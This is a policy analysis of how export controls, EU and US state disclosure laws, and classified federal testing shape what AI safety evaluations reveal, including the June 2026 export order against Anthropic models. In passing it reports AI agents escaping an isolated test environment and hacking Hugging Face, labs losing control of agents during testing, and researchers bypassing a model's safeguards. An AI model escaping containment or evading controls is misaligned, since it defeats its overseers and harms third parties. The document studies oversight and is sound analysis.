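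A company could abuse the exemption by calling ordinary product work a safety evaluation. Because elicitation improves a model's performance, the company could give foreign engineers weapons-related material mainly to build a better product. A vetted reviewer could also turn out to work for a foreign intelligence service. Records and audits would deter the first abuse and help investigators after the second, but the records would contain dangerous transcripts that someone would have to guard.

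Lehane asked for a broader exemption with fewer conditions. In his letter he refers to "vetted personnel" but doesn't propose who should vet them, and he mentions neither records nor audits for this work. The Bloomfield version is clearly better on this point. However, its system of approved organisations would suit large developers and their established contractors, while a small group of critics might never get approval.

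Export liability may also do some good by encouraging developers to test their models. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a developer has more reason to test if it could be held responsible for controlled information that the public version of its model gives to foreigners. Civil liability is strict, so a company can't avoid it by not testing.

In serious cases, liability could instead discourage testing. A wilful violation can be a crime, and a company that tested its model, found controlled output and released the model anyway is worse off than one that never checked. The chance of getting caught is also low, since writers at the Law Reform Institute note that a foreign user who queries a public model leaves little evidence for outsiders to find. Liability would encourage testing more reliably if the government gave companies credit for looking for problems and fixing what they found.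 Two of the three people behind the safe-harbour proposal, Khawam and Schnabel, work at the institute, so much of this legal analysis comes from one small group.

The government's most visible step since these requests tightened controls: in June 2026 it imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic's models. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes an exemption for the company's own foreign employees about two weeks later. The EAR's rule on publication had no special provision for AI evaluations in August 2026, and its rule on biological technology had none in January 2026. An agency could still have given a company a private answer or a long-term licence, and outsiders might not have heard about it.

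### Export law as a motive for secrecy

There is fairly good evidence that export law affects who takes part in evaluations. OpenAI told the White House that licensing was an obstacle to testing. Its 2024 GPT-4 study had excluded nearly all foreign persons, though for a different stated reason. The WMDP benchmark was released after legal advice was taken on export law.

The evidence that export law causes the gaps in public model reports is weak. The EAR don't prevent a company from publishing unclassified technology, so they can't be the reason it leaves something out of a public document. The ITAR can restrict publication, but only of military technical data. Neither set of rules should apply to harmless details such as sample sizes and refusal counts.

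Export law doesn't stop a developer from showing every transcript to an independent team made up entirely of US citizens, so such reviews should be common if the law were the main obstacle. The Future of Life Institute found that truly independent reviews were still rare in mid-2026. Fear of leaks, commercial secrecy and reluctance to invite criticism explain this better than the deemed-export rule does.

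OpenAI's letter is consistent with this. Lehane asked for easier sharing with vetted people, and he also asked the government to exempt sensitive technical data that companies give to CAISI from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. If both requests were granted, a company would show more to vetted people and no more to anyone else. The letter is also lobbying, and a company that wants lighter regulation has a reason to stress the harm regulation does.

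Developers may have a reason not to mention export law even when it affects what they disclose. A company that described a transcript as controlled would invite officials to ask which of its foreign employees had already read it. Silence is therefore poor evidence that the law played no part. Developers could remove much of the doubt by giving a reason for each important omission, such as "ITAR" or "information hazard". These reasons would rarely reveal anything dangerous. An American reviewer could then ask to see whatever the company had withheld only because of export law.

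## Laws that require disclosure but allow redaction, 2025 and 2026

Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers that redact a published safety report to describe what they removed and why. New York will require the same from January 2027. Under the European Union's arrangement, chosen in July 2025, developers that follow its code of practice send a nearly complete report to a regulator and have to publish only a summary. Readers in the two states can therefore see that something is missing, which the public may never learn under the EU code. However, no official routinely reads the material removed under the state laws, as one does in the EU.

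### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that signs writes a framework describing its general approach to managing severe risks, and a Model Report on each model. It sends both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

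The Model Report must contain most of what Reed and colleagues found missing from public reports. The developer must include all evaluation results relevant to severe risks and explain how it ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how people performed on the same tasks. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold.

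The developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection stops the developer from picking only reassuring transcripts. The developer must also include any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the developer has given it an interim version. The developer may redact only what national security laws require it to redact.

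The public gets much less. A developer publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and high-level descriptions are enough. The developer may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the Code doesn't require it to mark or explain the removals. The exception for commercial information is broad, since almost any bad test result could hurt sales.

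The Code sets no fines, but Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's powers to demand information and access to models were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. An ordinary system card can serve as this report.

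The company sends other information only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, it submits a summary of the risks from using its models internally, and it reports serious incidents within 15 days. California's public-records law doesn't apply to these filings.

SB 53 allows a company to redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, or to comply with any federal or state law. The company must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

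Of the two sets of export rules, only the ITAR would normally justify a redaction. To redact an EAR-controlled passage on producing a listed pathogen, the company would have to cite public safety, which is probably its real reason for withholding the passage.

No state official automatically receives the unredacted text. The attorney general, who alone can seek SB 53's civil penalties, could presumably demand it in an investigation. The law also protects employees who assess severe risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it forbids contracts that would prevent such reports. A tester who knew that a redaction hid only an embarrassing score could therefore report it. This may be the statute's best check on redactions, but it depends on an employee being willing to come forward.

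A larger weakness is that SB 53 requires only summaries. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. But a company that leaves a result out of its summary doesn't have to explain the omission, as it would a redaction.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The December version allowed less secrecy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says it required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to two state bodies and to have a yearly independent audit, with a redacted report for the public. According to the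 firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it into line with California's law.

The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has neither the unredacted access nor the audit. Its publication and redaction clauses match California's almost word for word. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations, but it has no whistleblower section. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

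| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement due a year later | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Published | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce severe risks | The framework, and a summary of risk assessments and results | As in California, with a framework "in detail" |
| Regulator only | The full framework and Model Report | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | As in California |
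| Grounds for redaction | In public: protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information. To the AI Office: national security laws | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | As in California |
| Must the developer explain? | No stated duty | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy permits | As in California |
| Must it keep the original? | Evaluation records for at least 10 years | Five years | Five years |
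| Who can check | The AI Office, except for national security redactions | The attorney general, in an investigation or lawsuit | The attorney general; the state's AI office may add reporting rules |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### One withheld result under the three regimes

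Suppose an American developer tests a model on 60 biological planning tasks. The model scores below the experts' average overall but above it in one sub-field. One transcript also contains a passage about a military agent covered by the ITAR. The developer wants to withhold the sub-field's name and score, and the transcript, from the public.

If the developer has signed the EU Code, the AI Office gets the sub-field, the score and the grading method. If the transcript materially informs the risk assessment, the Office also gets the transcript without the ITAR passage. The public summary might report only that the model reaches expert level on some biological tasks. The AI Office could judge whether that summary was fair, although readers couldn't tell what was missing.

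In California, the developer could publish its table of scores with one row blacked out and a note that it removed the row for public safety. A careful reader would infer that one sub-field was worrying. The developer could instead publish only the overall average, which would be true but might lead readers to conclude that the model was below expert level in every sub-field. The attorney general could argue that this was misleading, but would first have to find out about the sub-field.

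From January 2027, the same system card could also be used to meet New York's requirements. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, already combines the EU and California requirements in one document, so the extra paperwork should be modest.

The laws differ far more in their penalties than in the paperwork they require. A $1 million penalty under SB 53 is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to the law's main duties. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million.

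If the developer redacted the number of refusals instead, it would have trouble finding a lawful reason in either state, because refusal counts don't help an attacker and are hardly a trade secret. But an official who can't see the redacted number couldn't tell that the developer's stated reason was false.

### Sending controlled data to the AI Office

An American developer that sends a Model Report to Brussels exports any controlled technology in it. Much of the biological information could still be sent without a licence under the EAR, because Belgium belongs to the Australia Group. Information on the two toxins under stricter control, and any ITAR technical data, would normally need permission.

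The EU Code addresses this conflict by allowing redactions that national security laws require. It doesn't define those laws, but American export controls would very likely count, since protecting national security is one of their main purposes. It is less clear whether the law "requires" a redaction when the company could apply for an export licence. The company can't lawfully send the passage without a licence, but the Code's reporting rules don't require it to apply for one. A company that would rather not share a transcript could therefore leave the passage redacted indefinitely.

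The exception also covers only Model Reports. The Code's rule on serious incidents mentions redactions only to comply with EU law, yet an incident report has to describe the model's relevant outputs and any failure of the safeguards, and these descriptions could easily include controlled information. The rule on evaluation records that the AI Office can request has no stated exception. An American company would presumably obey US export law, which carries prison terms, and dispute the matter with the EU afterwards.

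Random sampling makes the conflict more likely. Suppose 2 percent of the transcripts in each of ten evaluations contain a controlled passage, and the developer sends five from each. The chance that at least one of the 50 samples is affected is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64 percent. The developer couldn't simply replace the affected transcript with a harmless one, because the sample would no longer be random. A multi-year licence that named the AI Office as a recipient would solve most of this, if the American agencies would grant it. It would also leave developers with less excuse for redacting.

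### The thin record of enforcement

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often developers have used California's redaction clause, or on which grounds. From January 2027, the state's annual reports will cover incidents and whistleblower complaints, but the law doesn't require them to cover redactions. Most of the gaps that outside groups found in model reports in 2025 and 2026 were unmarked omissions, which the clause doesn't cover.

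The best evidence on enforcement comes from a July 2026 cyber evaluation in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply. Most categories in the law's definition of a reportable incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

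California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

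If the figures are right, the public was not told about roughly two thirds of the incidents, and no redactions showed that they had been left out. Bonta had served a subpoena on the company in September. The California Attorney General's Office added in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. California can evidently uncover what a company leaves out of its public account when it investigates, but it started this investigation only because of a break-in at another company.

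New York is still preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

### What federal pre-emption would remove

Congress could override much of the state system through pre-emption, the rule that a valid federal law displaces a conflicting state one. SB 53 expressly yields to federal law, and it also yields where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The terms of a federal testing agreement could therefore determine what a developer must disclose to Californians.

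If a federal bill overrode the state rules without setting its own redaction rule, developers would no longer have to explain redactions or keep the unredacted originals. American readers would depend on voluntary reports and whatever summaries the EU Code produced. A better bill would keep the state duties and add a federal official to read the originals. That official could be a US person with a security clearance, who could lawfully read export-controlled and classified passages that the EU's AI Office can't.

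California and New York already let developers follow a federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's own rules, if the state's office has designated that standard as at least substantially equivalent. New York still requires a copy of each report, while California may accept a standard under which it receives none. Neither state allows this substitution for model reports.

### Whether companies should judge their own secrecy

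The argument for broad grounds for redaction is that companies will write more candidly if they can keep sensitive sentences from attackers, competitors and opposing lawyers. California's legislature accepted part of this argument when it kept incident reports and internal risk assessments out of public records, because publishing them could threaten public safety. Liability for misleading statements strengthens the argument, since the attorney general might challenge any sentence a company adds to a report. If the grounds were narrow, a cautious company could write a shorter summary instead, and the public would see neither the missing text nor any sign that it had been left out.

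The alleged gap between 27 public incidents and more than 80 acknowledged to investigators is consistent with companies telling officials more than they tell the public. But those investigators could issue subpoenas, so the gap is poor evidence that confidentiality alone makes a company candid.

The objection is that the company decides what is "necessary" to withhold, and it has the most to lose from a bad result. It may also limit its explanation by arguing that describing the redaction would be dangerous. That can be true when drawing attention to the topic is itself hazardous, but a company with something to hide would make the same claim. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while government bodies verify their claims. For redactions, however, the statute relies on companies'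 honesty and does little to ensure that anyone verifies them. Some developers voluntarily let outsiders review their redactions.

Broad grounds for redaction are acceptable if someone independent reads the original, which is why the EU's arrangement is stronger despite its meagre public summaries. The states could add independent review without publishing more. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would let more officials see what New York holds, but New York doesn't automatically receive the text redacted from model reports.

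The New York State Senate's text authorises the state's AI office to consider additional reporting requirements, so the office could probably issue a regulation requiring developers to submit the passages they redact. It wouldn't need to see every passage. If it asked each developer for the originals of five randomly chosen redactions a year, no company could be sure that a particular redaction would go unread.

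## US government testing moves behind classification, June 2026 onward

State officials rarely see what a developer has blacked out of a safety report, but CAISI, a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests the models itself. The large American developers give it new models, often before release, and it published some of its findings until June 2026. That month President Trump ordered a classified test of how well models can hack, and officials told CAISI to stop publishing.

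### What CAISI tested and published

The best source for CAISI's record is *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of 5 May 2026 from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST wrote that CAISI had by then "completed more than 40" evaluations. The total includes evaluations of advanced models that developers had not yet released, and NIST does not claim that the public had seen the results, so accounts that describe 40 published evaluations are wrong.

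The best-known published reports are about Chinese models. CAISI reported on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and on DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Between those reports, it evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but behind the leading American ones. NIST's news items also list a pre-release evaluation that CAISI ran with its British counterpart when it was called the US AI Safety Institute.

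Outsiders could follow much of this work. *US to evaluate upcoming models* describes how CAISI ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro against other models by combining nine widely used public benchmarks with one internal test, in which models had to translate software tools from one programming language to another. Anyone with enough computing power could rerun the public benchmarks.

The tests of unreleased American models were never very open. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards, and specialists from other agencies took part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which has not disclosed the benchmarks it plans to use. The May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allowed testing in classified settings. A Reuters story published by ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reports that the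 page announcing the agreements disappeared later that month and that officials did not immediately explain why.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a system for testing advanced models. They had to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

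The three bodies must develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

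The order's access period begins up to 30 days before a model's planned release to "other trusted partners". News reports usually count the 30 days back from public release, which may come later. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks and software firms on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government can have it from 1 September. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2026), a set of comments on the order by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Some industry officials thought that was too long.

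The order is less clear about who sets the threshold. Under one sentence, the three bodies determine it together. The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with other officials. The phrase could mean the threshold or the decision that a particular model has crossed it. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) takes it to cover designations of individual models. The Federation of American Scientists reads it more broadly and objects that one official would both set the standard and apply it. Under either reading, the NSA director makes the final decision on whether a given model is covered.

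The order has the three bodies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it names no one to decide what outsiders may see. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, read this as also being the NSA director's decision. That is plausibly how the system works in practice, but the sentence about sharing is addressed to all three bodies. The order doesn't entitle researchers to any results, or even developers to the assessments of their own models.

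The system has two large gaps. It covers only hacking, so a model could be very dangerous in biology and never qualify. It also gives the government access only to models that a company plans to release. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, which supports the order and its classified tests, estimates that the models AI companies kept for their own staff in early 2026 were about two months ahead of the public ones. It recommends that companies disclose those models to the government as well.

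The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing". Developers still have reason to cooperate, because the government is a large customer and has other ways to hurt a company that refuses. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo summarized the report in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. It came amid worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models internally. Some officials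 complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman answered only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

OpenAI had asked for nearly the opposite a week earlier. On 2 June it published a blueprint for federal law that would strengthen CAISI, a civilian agency, and make it the government's main evaluator of advanced models. Companies would have to submit models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that reviewed the blueprint line by line, points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would also develop many of its test methods with the companies whose models it evaluated.

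An evaluator without a veto suits a developer, and so does the blueprint's plan to replace state AI laws with a federal one. Civilian control would not guarantee openness either, since CAISI's work on unreleased models was mostly private when it was in charge. But a civilian agency can publish by default, without first having to decide to declassify its work as an intelligence agency would.

Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He accepted that the NSA had a role and praised its expertise. He argued for publishing mostly on competitive grounds, saying that open findings help American researchers and companies build better tests and that CAISI had warned businesses in its reports about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", wording that gives officials considerable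 discretion.

CAISI published again on 23 July, when it released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the British institute on a new Moonshot model. The report, updated on 12 August, is fairly informative. On a public test of 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. In a simulated company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole network in one of ten attempts.

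The text names Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, but refers to the American ones only as a group. So the pause was not absolute, since another report on a Chinese model came out during it. That fits Budd's argument, though nothing shows that his letter had any effect.

There seems to have been no further CAISI evaluation by early December. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that the unit had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had staff who reported to the White House. Its director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). In October, Scale AI, a data company, rather than CAISI, published a chemistry benchmark through a partnership between the two, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes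 first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The House Science Committee advanced a bill in June to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make it harder for a White House to sideline the unit.

### The unpublished testing framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the tests but not the framework, which observers had expected to read. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

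The next day, officials went through the document with a group of companies that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Companies that were not invited learned nothing about its contents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

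A few details leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the government would store models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them, and that officials from several offices would share the review. Politico's sources, cited by Semafor, expected the vetting to cover only the most advanced American products and leave out cheaper ones.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the process. It sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group objected chiefly to the executive branch choosing, without outside oversight, who could release and use powerful models. Allen also writes that the process has no legal authority.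 A voluntary arrangement needs little or no legal authority, so this objection depends on whether companies can actually refuse.

The government's first answer came quickly. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages with nearly everything greyed out. In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July.

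| Subject | What the public knows | What the government withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | They measure hacking ability | Tasks, scoring and results |
| Threshold | The NSA director decides whether a model is covered | Its level |
| Framework | Title, date, length and some leaked security terms | The text |
| Companies | Several that attended the August briefing | Who agreed to take part |
| Trusted partners | Officials named them to AI companies in 28 messages between June and September | Their identities |
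| Legal authority | A draft order from May includes a discussion of it | The discussion |

The earliest of the 28 messages is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework was complete, so officials were evidently approving partners before they had finished the rules for doing so. The government says it is withholding the names because they come from confidential customer lists, which is an ordinary and fairly good commercial reason.

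The government's reasons for withholding the framework are harder to accept. It cites the Act's national security exemption, which protects only properly classified information, but in August an official had defended keeping the framework private even though it was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or classified only some passages, but the government says it can't release any part of it. It also cites an exemption that protects internal deliberation and legal advice, which is an odd reason to withhold the framework if this is the finished version that officials showed to a group of technology companies.

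Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November, and the framework does not appear to have come out since.

### The case for classified benchmarks

Hacking tests contain material that deserves protection. A realistic test may use unfixed software flaws or methods the NSA uses against foreign governments. Semafor criticizes a wholly secret process but accepts that a government would want to keep knowledge of offensive cyber abilities private. A published threshold could also reveal which attacks American agencies consider hard and which they expect to stop.

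Training to the test is also a concern, but evaluators can guard against it by keeping questions private without classifying them. In July, NIST announced a separate testing platform that will grade models using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

But the order lets officials share assessments with developers, who could train to the test. Developers could also learn something about the threshold by asking whether a model is covered. Suppose a company saves seven versions of a model during training, each more capable than the last, and asks about the middle one first. Three yes-or-no answers would be enough to locate the threshold between two neighbouring versions. The framework may limit such questions, but outsiders cannot check. Classification may therefore hide the threshold from academics and foreign governments better than from the companies it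 applies to.

Secrecy also lets officials adjust the threshold for which models are covered without a public fight each time. James Sanders, one of the CNAS commentators, explains that a fixed threshold will cover more and more models as the technology improves, while a rising one covers only the most advanced. He adds that a classified process requires much more trust that officials are choosing well.

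None of these reasons explains why CAISI had to stop reporting scores on public benchmarks. Developers already have the questions, and a comparison like the one for DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't reveal any government methods.

### What outsiders lose

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, complains that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". UK AISI and CAISI published the kind of detail such scrutiny needs in their Kimi K3 report. Their simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would trigger an alarm, and contained a deliberate path for the attacker, so readers can conclude that success there does not prove a model could break into a well-defended bank. The report also states that Kimi K3's overall score is based on a single benchmark, while the other models' scores are based on more tasks.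 Publishing these facts helped no attacker. If the NSA's tests have similar weaknesses, only people with clearances can point them out.

A secret threshold also makes unequal treatment hard to prove. If two companies had equally capable models and the NSA director designated only one, its developer couldn't show that the other should have been covered too, and the public wouldn't know that either decision had been made. The worry is plausible because the government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, calls such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". She is an advocate, and there is no public evidence that officials have applied the threshold unfairly, though there could hardly be any while they withhold the threshold and the results.

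Semafor is less worried about the secrecy. It concedes that governments don't approve medicines or cars by secret methods, but argues that officials are not hiding a working science of AI safety, because none exists yet. In its view, the review's real use is to give the government a head start on new abilities. If that is right, the public loses less from the secrecy than critics fear. It also means that going through the review is not evidence that a model is safe, though a company could easily encourage people to think it is while the terms are secret.

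CAISI's reports compared Chinese and American models on the same tests, which no developer had chosen for its own product. Developers' reports seldom allow that comparison. Without public government reports, an academic who builds a new hacking test has fewer trusted scores to compare its results with.

Officials could keep the tasks secret and still publish the harmless facts that the STREAM standard lists for developers to report. They could also confirm that every developer faced the same threshold, and release the rules for access and confidentiality, redacting passages that would help someone steal a model.

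Classification restricts foreign experts more than export law does, because even a British tester would need a clearance that the United States accepts to read a classified assessment. A developer's own engineers would need one too. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not reply.

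## The June 2026 export-control order and foreign evaluators

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control order that cut off foreign testers' access to two American models, weeks before officials finished the voluntary testing framework. The order lasted 18 days, and the Commerce Department never published its evidence. The order also gave developers a new reason to be wary of outside reviewers, because a single report of a weakness had prompted it.

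### Eighteen days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to anyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. Within days, the government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do some security work it should have refused.

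A US official told Axios that officials first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, then sent the company an is-informed letter. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that fast, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

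The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the weakness grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter.

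Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, which it names, could match what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it. The government has published no equally specific reply.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained under control. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which is understandable because officials could choose the users of Mythos 5 by name but could not do that with Fable 5, a public product.

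Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless requests. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic in the withdrawal letter: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, points out that the letter includes no criteria for reinstating the requirement and no hearing or appeal.

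### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One is a section of the EAR that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

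The military-intelligence rule is a poor fit for a worldwide ban because it concerns listed countries, and a tester at a British government institute does not work for Chinese intelligence. The department could answer that a model open to the public in 200 countries will reach Chinese intelligence through some of them. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the risk a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using this rule against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

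The emerging-technology power has a procedural problem. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), four House members, two from each party, read the statute as requiring consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology, and asked Lutnick whether the department had done either. They also asked for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order, and for the names of the people who prepared them.

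### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown describes the order as the first time the department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from the model's source code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone with enough computing power run a copy). The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, before anyone had this kind of model in mind. Lutnick's letter doesn't identify the item that the models are supposedly needed to develop, produce or use.

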